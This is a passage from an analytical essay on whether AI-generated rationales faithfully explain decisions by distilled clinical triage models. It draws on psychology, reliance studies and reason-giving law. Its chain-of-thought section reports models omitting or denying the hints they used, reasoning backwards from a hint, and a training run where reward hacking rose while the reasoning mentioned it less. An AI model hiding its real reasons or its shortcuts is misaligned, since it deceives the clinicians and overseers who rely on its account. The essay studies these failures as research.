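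| It generates good rationales. | Doctors find the texts clear, informative and medically sound. | Whether the texts are true of the student |
| It explains the student's decisions. | The texts pass tests that a mere rationaliser would fail. | Other tasks, patients and models |

Wang argues that a system can predict choices accurately, describe them plausibly, or do both, without explaining them. A predictor can learn correlations between cases and choices without identifying what produced the choices, and a narrator can attach sensible psychological language to any choice. A system that combined the two would do well in most current evaluations, so doing well in them is not evidence that a system explains the choices.

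In his worked example, a language model predicts which gamble people will take and writes that they are averse to losses. But the same choices might come from a general dislike of risk, from comparing average winnings, or from attention to the most striking outcome. A model that saw the choice before explaining it could also have mentioned loss aversion because it is a familiar idea in psychology. To test this explanation, researchers would need pairs of gambles on which the rival accounts predict different choices, or they could change the reference point from which people count gains and losses.

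Wang generalises this into four requirements. Researchers should say exactly what the explanation is about (its target), rule out weaker rivals, choose evidence that suits the target, and limit the conclusion to what they tested. For the triage student, the target could be the facts in the note that influenced the student's answer. The obvious rival is a reasoning model that sees the note and the answer but has no other information about the student. If its rationales do as well as the favoured explainer's in every test, the tests give no evidence that the favoured explainer has special information about the student. Suitable evidence would come from edited notes. Success with adult stroke patients would not support claims about children.

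Wang does not object to valuing accurate prediction over a less accurate theory, even if nobody understands the mechanism, as long as nobody relabels the prediction as explanation. The case for prediction is stronger for decision models. An explainer that correctly predicts the student's answers both to ordinary notes and to notes with one or more facts changed has captured what the decisions depend on, because dependence consists in how the answers change under such edits. Wang's standard allows for this, since it counts interventions as good evidence. The difference between predicting and explaining then depends largely on which inputs the predictions cover. The written rationale must also convey what the explainer can predict, since a model could perfectly predict the effect of removing the ambulance and still write only about the droop.

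This kind of evidence is also much easier to gather about software than about people. An engineer can send a fast model the same note with a thousand different edits, and neither fatigue nor memory of earlier versions will affect its answers. So Wang's pessimism about explaining human decisions may not fully apply to models. He also declines to set a numerical threshold, arguing that different targets need different measures. That seems right, but it gives developers no definite point at which the evidence is good enough.

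On a more pragmatic view, explaining is a form of communication, and a rationale that helps someone understand or contest a decision is an explanation for that purpose. Wang accepts this for text written for users but treats it as a separate achievement. Such a rationale could satisfy the nurse, but a patient who wants to contest a decision may spend his effort refuting a consideration that played no part in it.

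### How people explain their own choices

Defenders of machine-written rationales sometimes point out that people's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable too. The best-known evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but from left to right they got 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, so position had a strong effect. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it.

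Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often do not observe the causes of their judgements. Instead, people rely on common ideas about what would be a sensible cause, such as the knit or sheerness of a stocking. An onlooker who had only heard about the situation could use the same ideas, and in several of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, onlookers' guesses closely resembled the participants' own reports. A reasoning model that reads a triage note and supplies the usual medical grounds is in an uncomfortably similar position.

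Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005 with an experiment on what they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps, even counting those who voiced a suspicion only afterwards. When they missed a swap, they generally explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had picked wore none.

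Because of the swap, the experimenter knows that the earrings cannot have been the reason for his choice. In everyday life, there is usually no way to know that a stated reason is false. A developer could run the same test on a reasoning model by giving it the wrong decision and checking whether it defends that decision as fluently as the right one.

Both experiments used minor choices between similar options, where people may have no firm reasons to report. The experiments do not show that a doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis is equally mistaken about her own reasons. Wang cites work that treats verbal reports as usable data under certain assumptions about how people produce them. He replies that the comparison with humans supports caution, since psychologists learned to check what people say about themselves. An outside reasoning model is also in a weaker position than the stocking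 shoppers, who were describing their own choices.

### Explanations and reliance on wrong answers

Unfaithful rationales would do less harm if readers treated them sceptically. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, illustrates the danger of overreliance with a doctor who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis without checking it against the symptoms.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested how written explanations affect people who receive advice from an AI. Its four conditions varied how finely the AI broke down its advice and whether an explanation came with it. The researchers looked separately at cases where the advice was right and where it was wrong.

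| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| People followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| People overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. Overall, explanations increased appropriate reliance (following good advice and overriding bad advice) by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with the other. All of that gain came from people agreeing more often when the AI was right. But the researchers found no sign that explanations affected agreement differently for right and wrong advice, so they warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

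People in both conditions failed to override most of the wrong advice. The data do not show that explanations made people worse at catching errors, but they are compatible with a moderate harm. An AI that is usually right could make its users more accurate just because they agree with it more. In the triage case, the nurse would gain little protection on the patients for whom the fast model is wrong.

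Pointing readers to something they can check seems to be more useful than giving them a fluent argument. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and did not evaluate what it said. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier work in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, whereas clickable sources helped people accept the correct ones and reject the others.

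Explanations can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights always misrepresented what the model had used. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness as a separate quality from plausibility and faithfulness, and wants researchers to evaluate each one.

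### Legal duties to give reasons

Some laws already require organisations to give reasons for decisions about people, and a merely plausible rationale may not satisfy them. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender who refuses credit to state the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not let a lender say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

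The commentary gives the example of a scoring system that counts the age of the applicant's car. If the car's age was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The rule therefore requires a faithful reason, even if it is not a plausible one. It does not require a justification, and the lender need not even say how or why the factor counted against the applicant. A bank that sent applicants a reasoning model's account of a fast model's refusals would comply only if the factors in that account were the ones the fast model had used.

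In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in guidance that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty. Such guidance can change with the government, but the duty to state specific reasons is in the Act itself, so a regulator cannot abolish it by withdrawing guidance.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar refusal in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the facts. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit standing as insufficient. She asked how the assessment worked. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

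The court held that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far changes in her personal data would have changed the result, which is very close to defining an explanation by dependence. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that if the company reported a different result to her from that of the "actual" profiling, the company must explain the actual result. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

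The judgment still stands, but the GDPR may change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on a package of amendments to EU data law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU institutions will now negotiate the package, so the amendments are not yet law.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a further right for people affected by decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

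This wording is less demanding than the court's. It does not mention the principles actually applied, and "the decision" is the organisation's, which may include a human judgement made after seeing the model's answer. A hospital could perhaps comply by describing the nurse's reasons and saying that she consulted a model, without explaining what led to the model's answer. The consumer organisation BEUC argues for a stricter reading in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It maintains that the court's interpretation of "meaningful information" also applies to Article 86, because both rights exist so that people can challenge decisions. No judgment has settled this question, and BEUC has asked the EU for guidelines.

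It is also unclear how much practical effect the right has in late 2026. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that date for all provisions that the EU's amending law did not postpone. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the systems that Article 86 covers, those rules apply only from 2 December 2027, and a company could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. Emergency triage systems are on the Act's list of high-risk systems, so the stroke patient's family may eventually be able to ask a hospital for an explanation. The hospital would then have to decide whether a reasoning model's two sentences are an honest answer.

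## Whether the teacher's reasons can count as the student's

If the hospital's fast model learned from a reasoning teacher, the hospital has a tempting answer for the family. The teacher can write out its reasons for treating a stroke at once, and the student learned to decide from that teacher, so the hospital could pass on the teacher's reasons as the student's. The argument has three premises:

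1. The teacher's chain of thought truly reports why the teacher decided as it did.
2. The student decides as the teacher does.
3. Models that decide alike depend on the same evidence.

If all three are true, the teacher's chain of thought explains the student's decision.

### The argument at its strongest

The argument is most convincing when teacher and student are the same network, as they are for the SII-Decision models. The teacher's chain precedes its answer and is part of the input that produces that answer, so the chain is well placed to influence the decision. Whatever the network had learned about strokes was already in its weights when distillation began.

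People seem to learn in a similar way. A doctor who diagnosed her first hundred strokes step by step may later recognise one at a glance. If someone asks her why she prioritised a patient, she will probably give the textbook reasons, and most of us would accept them.

A defender can also argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if a student gave the same answers as its teacher to ten thousand varied questions while relying on different features of those questions. Soft targets strengthen this argument because the student has to match the probability the teacher assigns to each answer, not just its top answer, which leaves fewer ways to succeed using different features.

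### Do chains of thought report the teacher's reasons?

Many researchers assume that a model's chain of thought is a true account of its computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument relied on this assumption. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

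Barez and colleagues set out the requirements for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must matter to the answer, so that replacing a step with its opposite would affect the answer. The answer must come from those steps and not from something outside them. The chain must also disclose all the critical causes, although it need not describe every internal computation. They prefer the reasoning to be sound but do not strictly require it, since a model can reason badly.

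Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that chains can fail these conditions. They reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, and their chains never mentioned the pattern. When that letter was wrong, the models still argued for it in detail. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

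Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models that did have it, adding a hint such as "the answer is C" to the question. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In tests by James Chua and Owain Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without that training. The difference between DeepSeek-R1's two figures suggests that the result depends a good deal on the kind of hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models writing that they saw no hints in a question while evidently using one.

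Researchers can sometimes look inside a network to see how it reached an answer. In a case that Barez and colleagues retell, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation of several steps that ended in 4. An analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

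A triage note can contain hints too. If a relative told the nurse that it was "probably nothing", the teacher may lean towards "can wait" and then write a plausible medical justification for waiting.

Hints planted by researchers are still somewhat artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether one film came out later than another. The questions in each pair differ only in the order of the things compared, so the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. One pair compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no when asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat. When asked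 whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it answered no again, on the grounds that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. It answered no to the first version 198 times out of 200 and to the reversed version 126 times.

The researchers collected ten answers to every question from each model. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other and its errors followed a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%. The rates were much lower for models that reason at length, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

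Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks almost perfect in one study and poor in another, but the two rates have different denominators. Tests with hints normally count only the questions where the hint changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all pairs, including the many where no bias affected the answer. A low rate in their study means that silent biases rarely decided the answers to these questions, but it does not show that the model would mention a bias that did.

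Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that changing the order of a question might change which facts a model recalls, and that different facts could lead to different answers without any rationalising. They found evidence against this explanation, since the network's internal activity partly encodes the bias before the reasoning begins, but they regard their evidence as preliminary.

### Omitted causes and false reasons

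A chain of thought that leaves out a hint could still be accurate in what it includes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that researchers have confused unfaithful chains with incomplete ones. A network computes many things in parallel, so any short text about it must omit something. Zaman and Srivastava first repeated the usual test on three small language models, with hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. At least 80% of the chains did not mention a hint that had changed the answer.

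They then checked whether those same chains affected the answer. When they replaced the whole chain with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model and type of hint. They also made the model unlearn single steps of its reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, this changed the answer for at least half of the chains they could test. The hint may therefore have worked partly through the written reasoning without being named in it.

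Zaman and Srivastava also sampled up to 128 chains for each question and calculated how likely it is that at least one of $k$ chains mentions the hint. If $n$ chains end in the hinted answer and $c$ of them mention the hint, this probability is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 16 chains, the figure for the professor's remark came close to 0.9 for one of the models. The researchers see this as a sign that the model can report the hint but often doesn't. Extra chains made little difference for hints hidden in the formatting or in a data field.

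The 0.9 is less reassuring for someone who reads a single chain. If 16 of 128 chains mention the hint, the formula gives about 0.90 for $k = 16$, but any one chain has a one-in-eight chance of mentioning it. The engineer in the emergency department cares about omissions. A chain that correctly cites the facial droop but leaves out the ambulance would be incomplete in Zaman and Srivastava's sense, and it still would not reveal the fault she is looking for.

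Training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The analysis looked for reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

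| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model was taking more shortcuts and writing about them less. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the amount the model wrote about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop.

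The published training methods for GLiDE and SII-Decision include no such pressure, so this result may not apply to their teachers. GLiDE's developers kept only chains that ended in the correct answer, a much milder form of selection. But a hospital could easily create such pressure with good intentions. If it penalised its triage teacher for mentioning a patient's race, the teacher might learn to stop mentioning race but keep using it.

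There is very little direct evidence about medical decisions. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) found only one clinical study that tested whether a model's stated reasoning caused its answers, and that study used multiple-choice questions.

These studies make it unsafe to treat a chain as a complete account of why the teacher decided as it did. Many chains seem to contain some of the real causes, and chains from models that reason at length include them more often than chains from older models. The premise is probably partly true, and holds more often for some tasks than for others.

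### Tasks that need a chain of thought

Defenders of chains of thought have a good reply to much of this evidence, which is that the tests often use questions a model could answer without writing anything. If a task requires intermediate steps, the model has to write them in its chain. Barez and colleagues discuss this view and accept that researchers should judge chains task by task. If a teacher has to multiply a child's weight by a dose per kilogram and then divide by three, the product in its chain is very likely the number it went on to use.

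Extra text can also help for other reasons. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved new problems after researchers gave them meaningless filler such as dots, apparently because more tokens allow more computation. So even on a hard task, an improvement in accuracy does not prove that the content of the chain caused it.

According to the reply, the teacher's chain is trustworthy provided that the task can't be done without one, but a distilled student does the task without one. If the student picks the right dose in a single pass, it may have learned to do the multiplication inside its layers, or it may have learned that children of about this age usually get this dose. The teacher's need for the chain is no evidence of which one the student learned.

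In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues proposed testing whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by removing it and checking whether the answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) reports their argument that if the answer stays the same, there is "no strong reason to believe that such reasoning would be faithful". In the one family of models they tested, chains became more faithful by this measure up to 13 billion parameters and less faithful after that, presumably because the largest models could often reach the same answer without them. The 2024 paper questions whether that pattern holds for other models.

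SII-Decision-style distillation trains a network to give the same answer with or without a chain of reasoning. The better this training works, the more likely the network is to fail Lanham's test, which checks whether the answer depends on the chain. If someone then has the network write a chain for a patient, that chain makes no difference to its answer.

Failing the test does not prove that a chain is unfaithful, since a network could go through the same considerations internally. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found only an indirect link between failing the test and having an unfaithful chain. Answers mostly stayed the same with and without a chain when the model already had a strong belief about the question, but unfaithful chains were more common when its belief was weak. If that pattern holds for triage, GLiDE was trained on the teacher's reasoning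 in the cases where it was more likely to be unfaithful, because the training used that reasoning only when the teacher was less than 80% sure without it.

The first two premises also tend to fail on different tasks. The larger SII-Decision student lost most of the gain from reasoning on difficult academic questions, where one would most expect a chain to affect the answer, and kept most of it on tasks such as recognising an emotion. So the student is least likely to decide as the teacher does on the tasks where the teacher's chain is most likely to describe how the teacher decides. Triage probably falls between the two. Recognising a stroke from a droop and slurred speech is close to emotion recognition, while working out whether a patient is still within the time limit for a treatment is closer to arithmetic.

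### The same network with and without reasoning

The student models in Stanton and colleagues' study often disagreed with their teachers, and the teacher's reasons can't explain the student's decision in those cases. A defender of the method can still claim that the teacher's reasons are also the student's when the two models agree. That restriction is fair for a student with the same weights as its teacher, provided that the network uses the same evidence in both modes.

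*Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 models of several sizes with their normal reasoning and with prompts that made them skip or shorten it, without changing the weights. In one part of the benchmark, they added irrelevant cues to mathematical questions, such as a remark about which answer most other people had chosen, and counted how often the model's answer changed. In other parts, they asked the same question in two settings, or looked for conflicts between a model's private reasoning and the explanation it gave the user.

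All three kinds of inconsistency increased when the models skipped or shortened their reasoning. The increase for irrelevant cues matters most for a fast student, because the same network relied on these cues more often when it answered immediately.

Yang and colleagues did not train the models to answer directly, and training on the probabilities after reasoning might remove some of this weakness. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that models with the same weights must decide for the same reasons. Kev, the open imitation of Jev, adds to this doubt, because starting from a version that thinks before answering did not help it with questions that need several steps.

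### Two cues that always occur together

The remaining premise, that models which decide alike depend on the same evidence, fails even in very simple cases. Suppose a hospital's training data contain 1,000 triage notes. In 200 of them, the patient has a drooping face and came by ambulance, and in the other 800 neither is true. Let $d$ be 1 if the note mentions facial droop and 0 if it does not, and let $a$ be the same for the ambulance. Each model gives "immediate" the probability

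$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_d\, d + w_a\, a - 3.$$

The teacher relies only on the droop, with $w_d = 6$ and $w_a = 0$. One student relies only on the ambulance, with $w_d = 0$ and $w_a = 6$. Another gives both cues a weight of 3.

| Note | Number in training | Teacher | Student relying on the ambulance | Student relying on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droop and ambulance | 200 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
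| Neither | 800 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Droop, walked in | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Ambulance, no droop | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Both students match the teacher's probabilities exactly on the training notes, so each has zero KL divergence from the teacher. Soft targets don't help, because the teacher's probabilities contain no information about which cue produced them. If the hospital tests the students on more notes where the cues occur together, they will again match the teacher exactly, because the cues always agree.

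Now suppose the hospital starts to use the student that relies on the ambulance, and the two cues no longer always occur together. Among the next 1,000 patients, 150 have both cues, 700 have neither, 50 have a drooping face but walked in, and 100 came by ambulance without a drooping face. Teacher and student still agree on 850 patients. But the student fails to prioritise 50 of the 200 patients with a drooping face. For the other 150, both models answer "immediate", and the teacher's chain would cite the droop although the student relied on the ambulance.

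The starting weights determine which of the two students training produces, and the teacher's choice of evidence has no effect. For a single note with target probability $t$, the slope of the loss is $(p - t)\,d$ for the droop's weight and $(p - t)\,a$ for the ambulance's weight. Since $d = a$ in every training note, the two slopes are always equal, so ordinary gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount at each step and the difference between them never changes. A student that starts with both weights at zero ends with 3 and 3. If the ambulance's weight starts 6 points higher, the student ends up relying on the ambulance alone.

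This both supports and weakens the strongest form of the argument. If the student starts from the teacher's weights, it also starts with the teacher's tendency to rely on some cues more than others, which is a real reason to expect them to share evidence. But that is the tendency the network has when it answers directly. If its direct answer relies on the ambulance and its written reasoning then uses the droop, the training notes above would leave the student relying on the ambulance. Real networks have billions of interacting weights, so their behaviour will be less tidy than this, but the same problem arises when their training data do not separate two cues.

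A few exceptions in the data would help. If the training set also included 10 patients with a drooping face who had walked in, the student that relies on the ambulance would have a divergence of about 2.7 on each of them, and training would tend to reduce it. But averaged over about 1,000 notes, these divergences would add only about 0.027 to the loss, which a developer watching the average could easily take for noise.

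These exceptions also show how to repair the premise. Write $T(x)$ for the teacher's answer and $D(x)$ for the student's. If

$$D(x') = T(x')$$

for the original note and for every edited version $x'$, then by definition the two decisions depend on the same facts. The defender can have the conclusion, but only by checking the student's answers to edited notes. At that point, the edited notes provide the evidence, and it no longer matters that the student learned from this teacher.

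### Attributions after distillation

The two-cue example shows one possible outcome, but we need experiments to find out what usually happens. Researchers have mostly studied image classifiers, using attributions, which score each part of the input by how much it affected the decision. For a photograph, these scores form a heat map.

Several of these studies have found that a student can match its teacher's accuracy but not its attributions. *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020) distilled an image network into versions with a half, a quarter and an eighth as many channels, and measured how far each student's heat maps departed from the teacher's, separately from accuracy. Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021), in *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, found that after ordinary distillation, explanations of the student's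 predictions were not consistent with explanations of the teacher's. They proposed also training the student on an approximation of the teacher's explanations.

*Good Teachers Explain* (2024) likewise added a term to the loss that rewards students for explanations similar to their teachers'. The students then agreed with their teachers more often, and their explanations became more similar. This suggests that matching outputs alone had left differences between the students and their teachers.

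In *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) distilled ResNet-152, a large image network, into the smaller ResNet-34, varying how much weight the student gave to the teacher's probabilities relative to the correct labels. They then used outlines drawn by people to measure how much of each heat map fell on the object in the picture. They used both coarse and fine heat maps and scored each kind in two ways.

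With 90% of the weight on the teacher, all four scores were worse than for a ResNet-34 trained without distillation, one of them by 26.8%. Accuracy and the best of the scores improved slightly when the teacher's weight was 10%. One of the scores for fine heat maps fell in every setting, by at least about 8%. A small vision transformer student improved on all four scores.

This experiment tests inheritance only indirectly, because it compares the students with human outlines rather than with the teacher's own heat maps. A student that perfectly inherited a teacher's bad habit could therefore get a low score. A more informative result is that ResNet-34's scores hardly varied when it learned from three very different teachers. Czufarow and Babin conclude that the student's own design limits what it can inherit. This conclusion fits the two-cue example, where the student's starting point determined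 which cue it used.

Teachers do have some influence on which features their students use. Adhane, Dehshibi and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation*, found that an image student trained with a teacher's guidance learned more of the relevant features and discarded more of the irrelevant ones. A triage student may well come to rely on some of the same features as its teacher. But heat maps of photographs are very different evidence from notes about patients, and attribution methods have weaknesses, so the size of this effect in language-based decision models is an open question.

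### What the teacher's reasons do explain

The full argument that the student inherits the teacher's reasons fails. Chains of thought are incomplete reports of a model's reasoning, students do not always decide as their teachers do, and a student can agree with its teacher on ordinary cases while relying on different evidence. The teacher's reasons can still explain why training pushed the student towards a decision.

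For the 70-year-old woman with an aching jaw, the teacher's reasoning about jaw pain and nausea made it favour "immediate". This raised the soft target for "immediate", and training moved the student towards that target. If the chain of thought accurately reflects how the teacher decided, the sentence about jaw pain is part of the reason the student now leans towards "immediate" for notes like hers, even if the student learned only that patients over 65 should go first.

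The same thing happens among people. A shop manager who once lost money on a forgery may tell a new assistant to refuse torn banknotes. The manager's experience explains why the assistant has this rule, but the assistant decides by checking for tears. To predict which notes the assistant will refuse, we need to know about that check.

Even the modest claim has two conditions. The teacher must have written the chain during training, which rules out a chain it writes today for a new patient. The chain must also have affected the target. In GLiDE's main training stage, the stroke patient's note would have failed this second condition, because the teacher was already sure enough without reasoning. In SII-Decision's method, the chains affect the target for every training question, so the claim applies more widely. Nobody has grounds to make the claim about Jev, which has no known reasoning teacher.

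For a new patient, then, the teacher's reasons have two legitimate uses. They can justify the decision if they are medically sound and the student reached the same answer. The engineer can also use them to choose which facts to vary when she examines the student, starting with the droop and the slurred speech. She would have to add the ambulance herself, because it does not appear in the teacher's chain.

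## How rationales are written after the decision

Training leaves no chain of thought for a new patient, so if the hospital wants reasons, a model has to write them after the student has decided. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) defines this kind of explainer as a function that takes the case (the note $x$) and the decision (the student's answer $y = D(x)$) and returns a text $r$. Developers can also hide the decision from an explainer or add measurements of the student to its input. An explainer's inputs limit what its text can reveal about the student.

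### Solving the case afresh

A label-blind rationale comes from an explainer that is not given the student's decision. For the stroke patient, the student returns "immediate" and the software stores that answer. The teacher then receives the same note and question, writes out its reasoning, and also answers "immediate". The software finds that the answers match and attaches the teacher's sentences about facial droop and slurred speech to the student's decision.

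The teacher's rationale gives the nurse a useful second opinion, because the student's answer could not influence it. But it is very weak evidence about the student, because the teacher would have written the same sentences if the student had answered "can wait", or if the hospital had replaced the student with a different model.

The software also needs a rule for cases where the student's and teacher's answers differ. It can drop the rationale, show both answers, or ask the teacher to explain the student's decision instead. It could also keep sampling the teacher's chains of thought until one ends in the student's answer, but this is a bad idea because it will usually find such a chain even when most of the teacher's chains disagree with the student. Suppose the student's answer for a certain patient is "can wait", and one in ten of the teacher's chains ends in that answer. The chance that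 at least one of 22 chains does so is $1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$.

Write $p(r \mid x)$ for the probability that the teacher writes the chain $r$, and $p(y \mid x, r)$ for the probability that it then answers $y$. Keeping only the chains that end in $y$ produces the distribution

$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

Resampling until the teacher answers $y$ gives the teacher's chains conditional on that answer. It is therefore a slow way to get a justification for a chosen answer from the teacher.

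### Defending a given decision

To get a label-conditioned rationale, the developer puts the student's decision in the teacher's prompt and asks for reasons. The rationale for the stroke patient may be almost the same as before. The difference is clearer for the 70-year-old woman with nausea, tiredness and an aching jaw. If the student answers "can wait", a label-blind teacher would probably give a different answer. A teacher given that decision can support it by citing that she walked in and reports no chest pain, and the nurse never learns that the teacher would have answered differently on its own.

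Researchers first used such rationales mainly as training data. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, reason through common-sense questions, and kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked again, a step they called rationalization. They then deleted the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided. GPT-J got 60.0% of test questions right after training on answers alone, 68.8% after training on the correct rationales it wrote without hints, and 72.5% when those written with hints were included.

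Rationales written from a known answer can evidently be good training material. But they can't be a record of how GPT-J first answered those questions, because it had answered them wrongly. Some of the rationales in the study were also circular, with the form "The answer must have a certain property, this option has it, so this option is correct." A triage version would be "This patient cannot wait, and 'immediate' means without waiting."

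Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023), in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, split the work between two models. One predicts the answer, and the other, the Rationalizer, explains whatever answer it receives. To stop the Rationalizer from writing general remarks that would fit any answer, they trained it with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(e \mid x, y) - \lambda\, H(e \mid x), \qquad \lambda = 10^{-4}.$$

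The first term rewards the Rationalizer for reproducing the example explanation $e$. In the second, $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of its predictions when the answer is masked. The Rationalizer lowers its loss by predicting the explanation confidently only when it is given the answer.

The researchers then gave the Rationalizer every possible answer to each test question. It wrote a different explanation for each answer on 93.7% of the questions, compared with 87.7% without the entropy term. A single model trained to write both the answer and the explanation did so on 72.6%. Veerubhotla and colleagues consider giving different answers different explanations necessary for faithfulness. That seems right, since a text that fits both "immediate" and "can wait" doesn't explain why either was chosen. Yet a high score also means that the Rationalizer can write a justification for any answer.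 If a triage note has three allowed answers, two of the three explanations would justify decisions that the student never made.

### Reasoning forwards or backwards

The explainer's instructions also affect the text. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained language models to predict the outcomes of Chinese criminal cases. They gave a larger teacher model each case's facts and the court's judgment, and it wrote reasoning for the smaller models to imitate. In early experiments, the teacher started from the judgment and worked backwards. The researchers then required four steps in a fixed order: the key facts, the relevant statutes, the charge and the sentence.

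The smaller models first learned to imitate this reasoning through supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for correct outcomes, completing all four steps, and steps that fitted together. To test the models, legal collaborators changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the grade of an injury or the quantity of drugs. The counterfactual consistency rate is the share of cases in which the model's cited statute, charge or sentence then changed as expected under the law.

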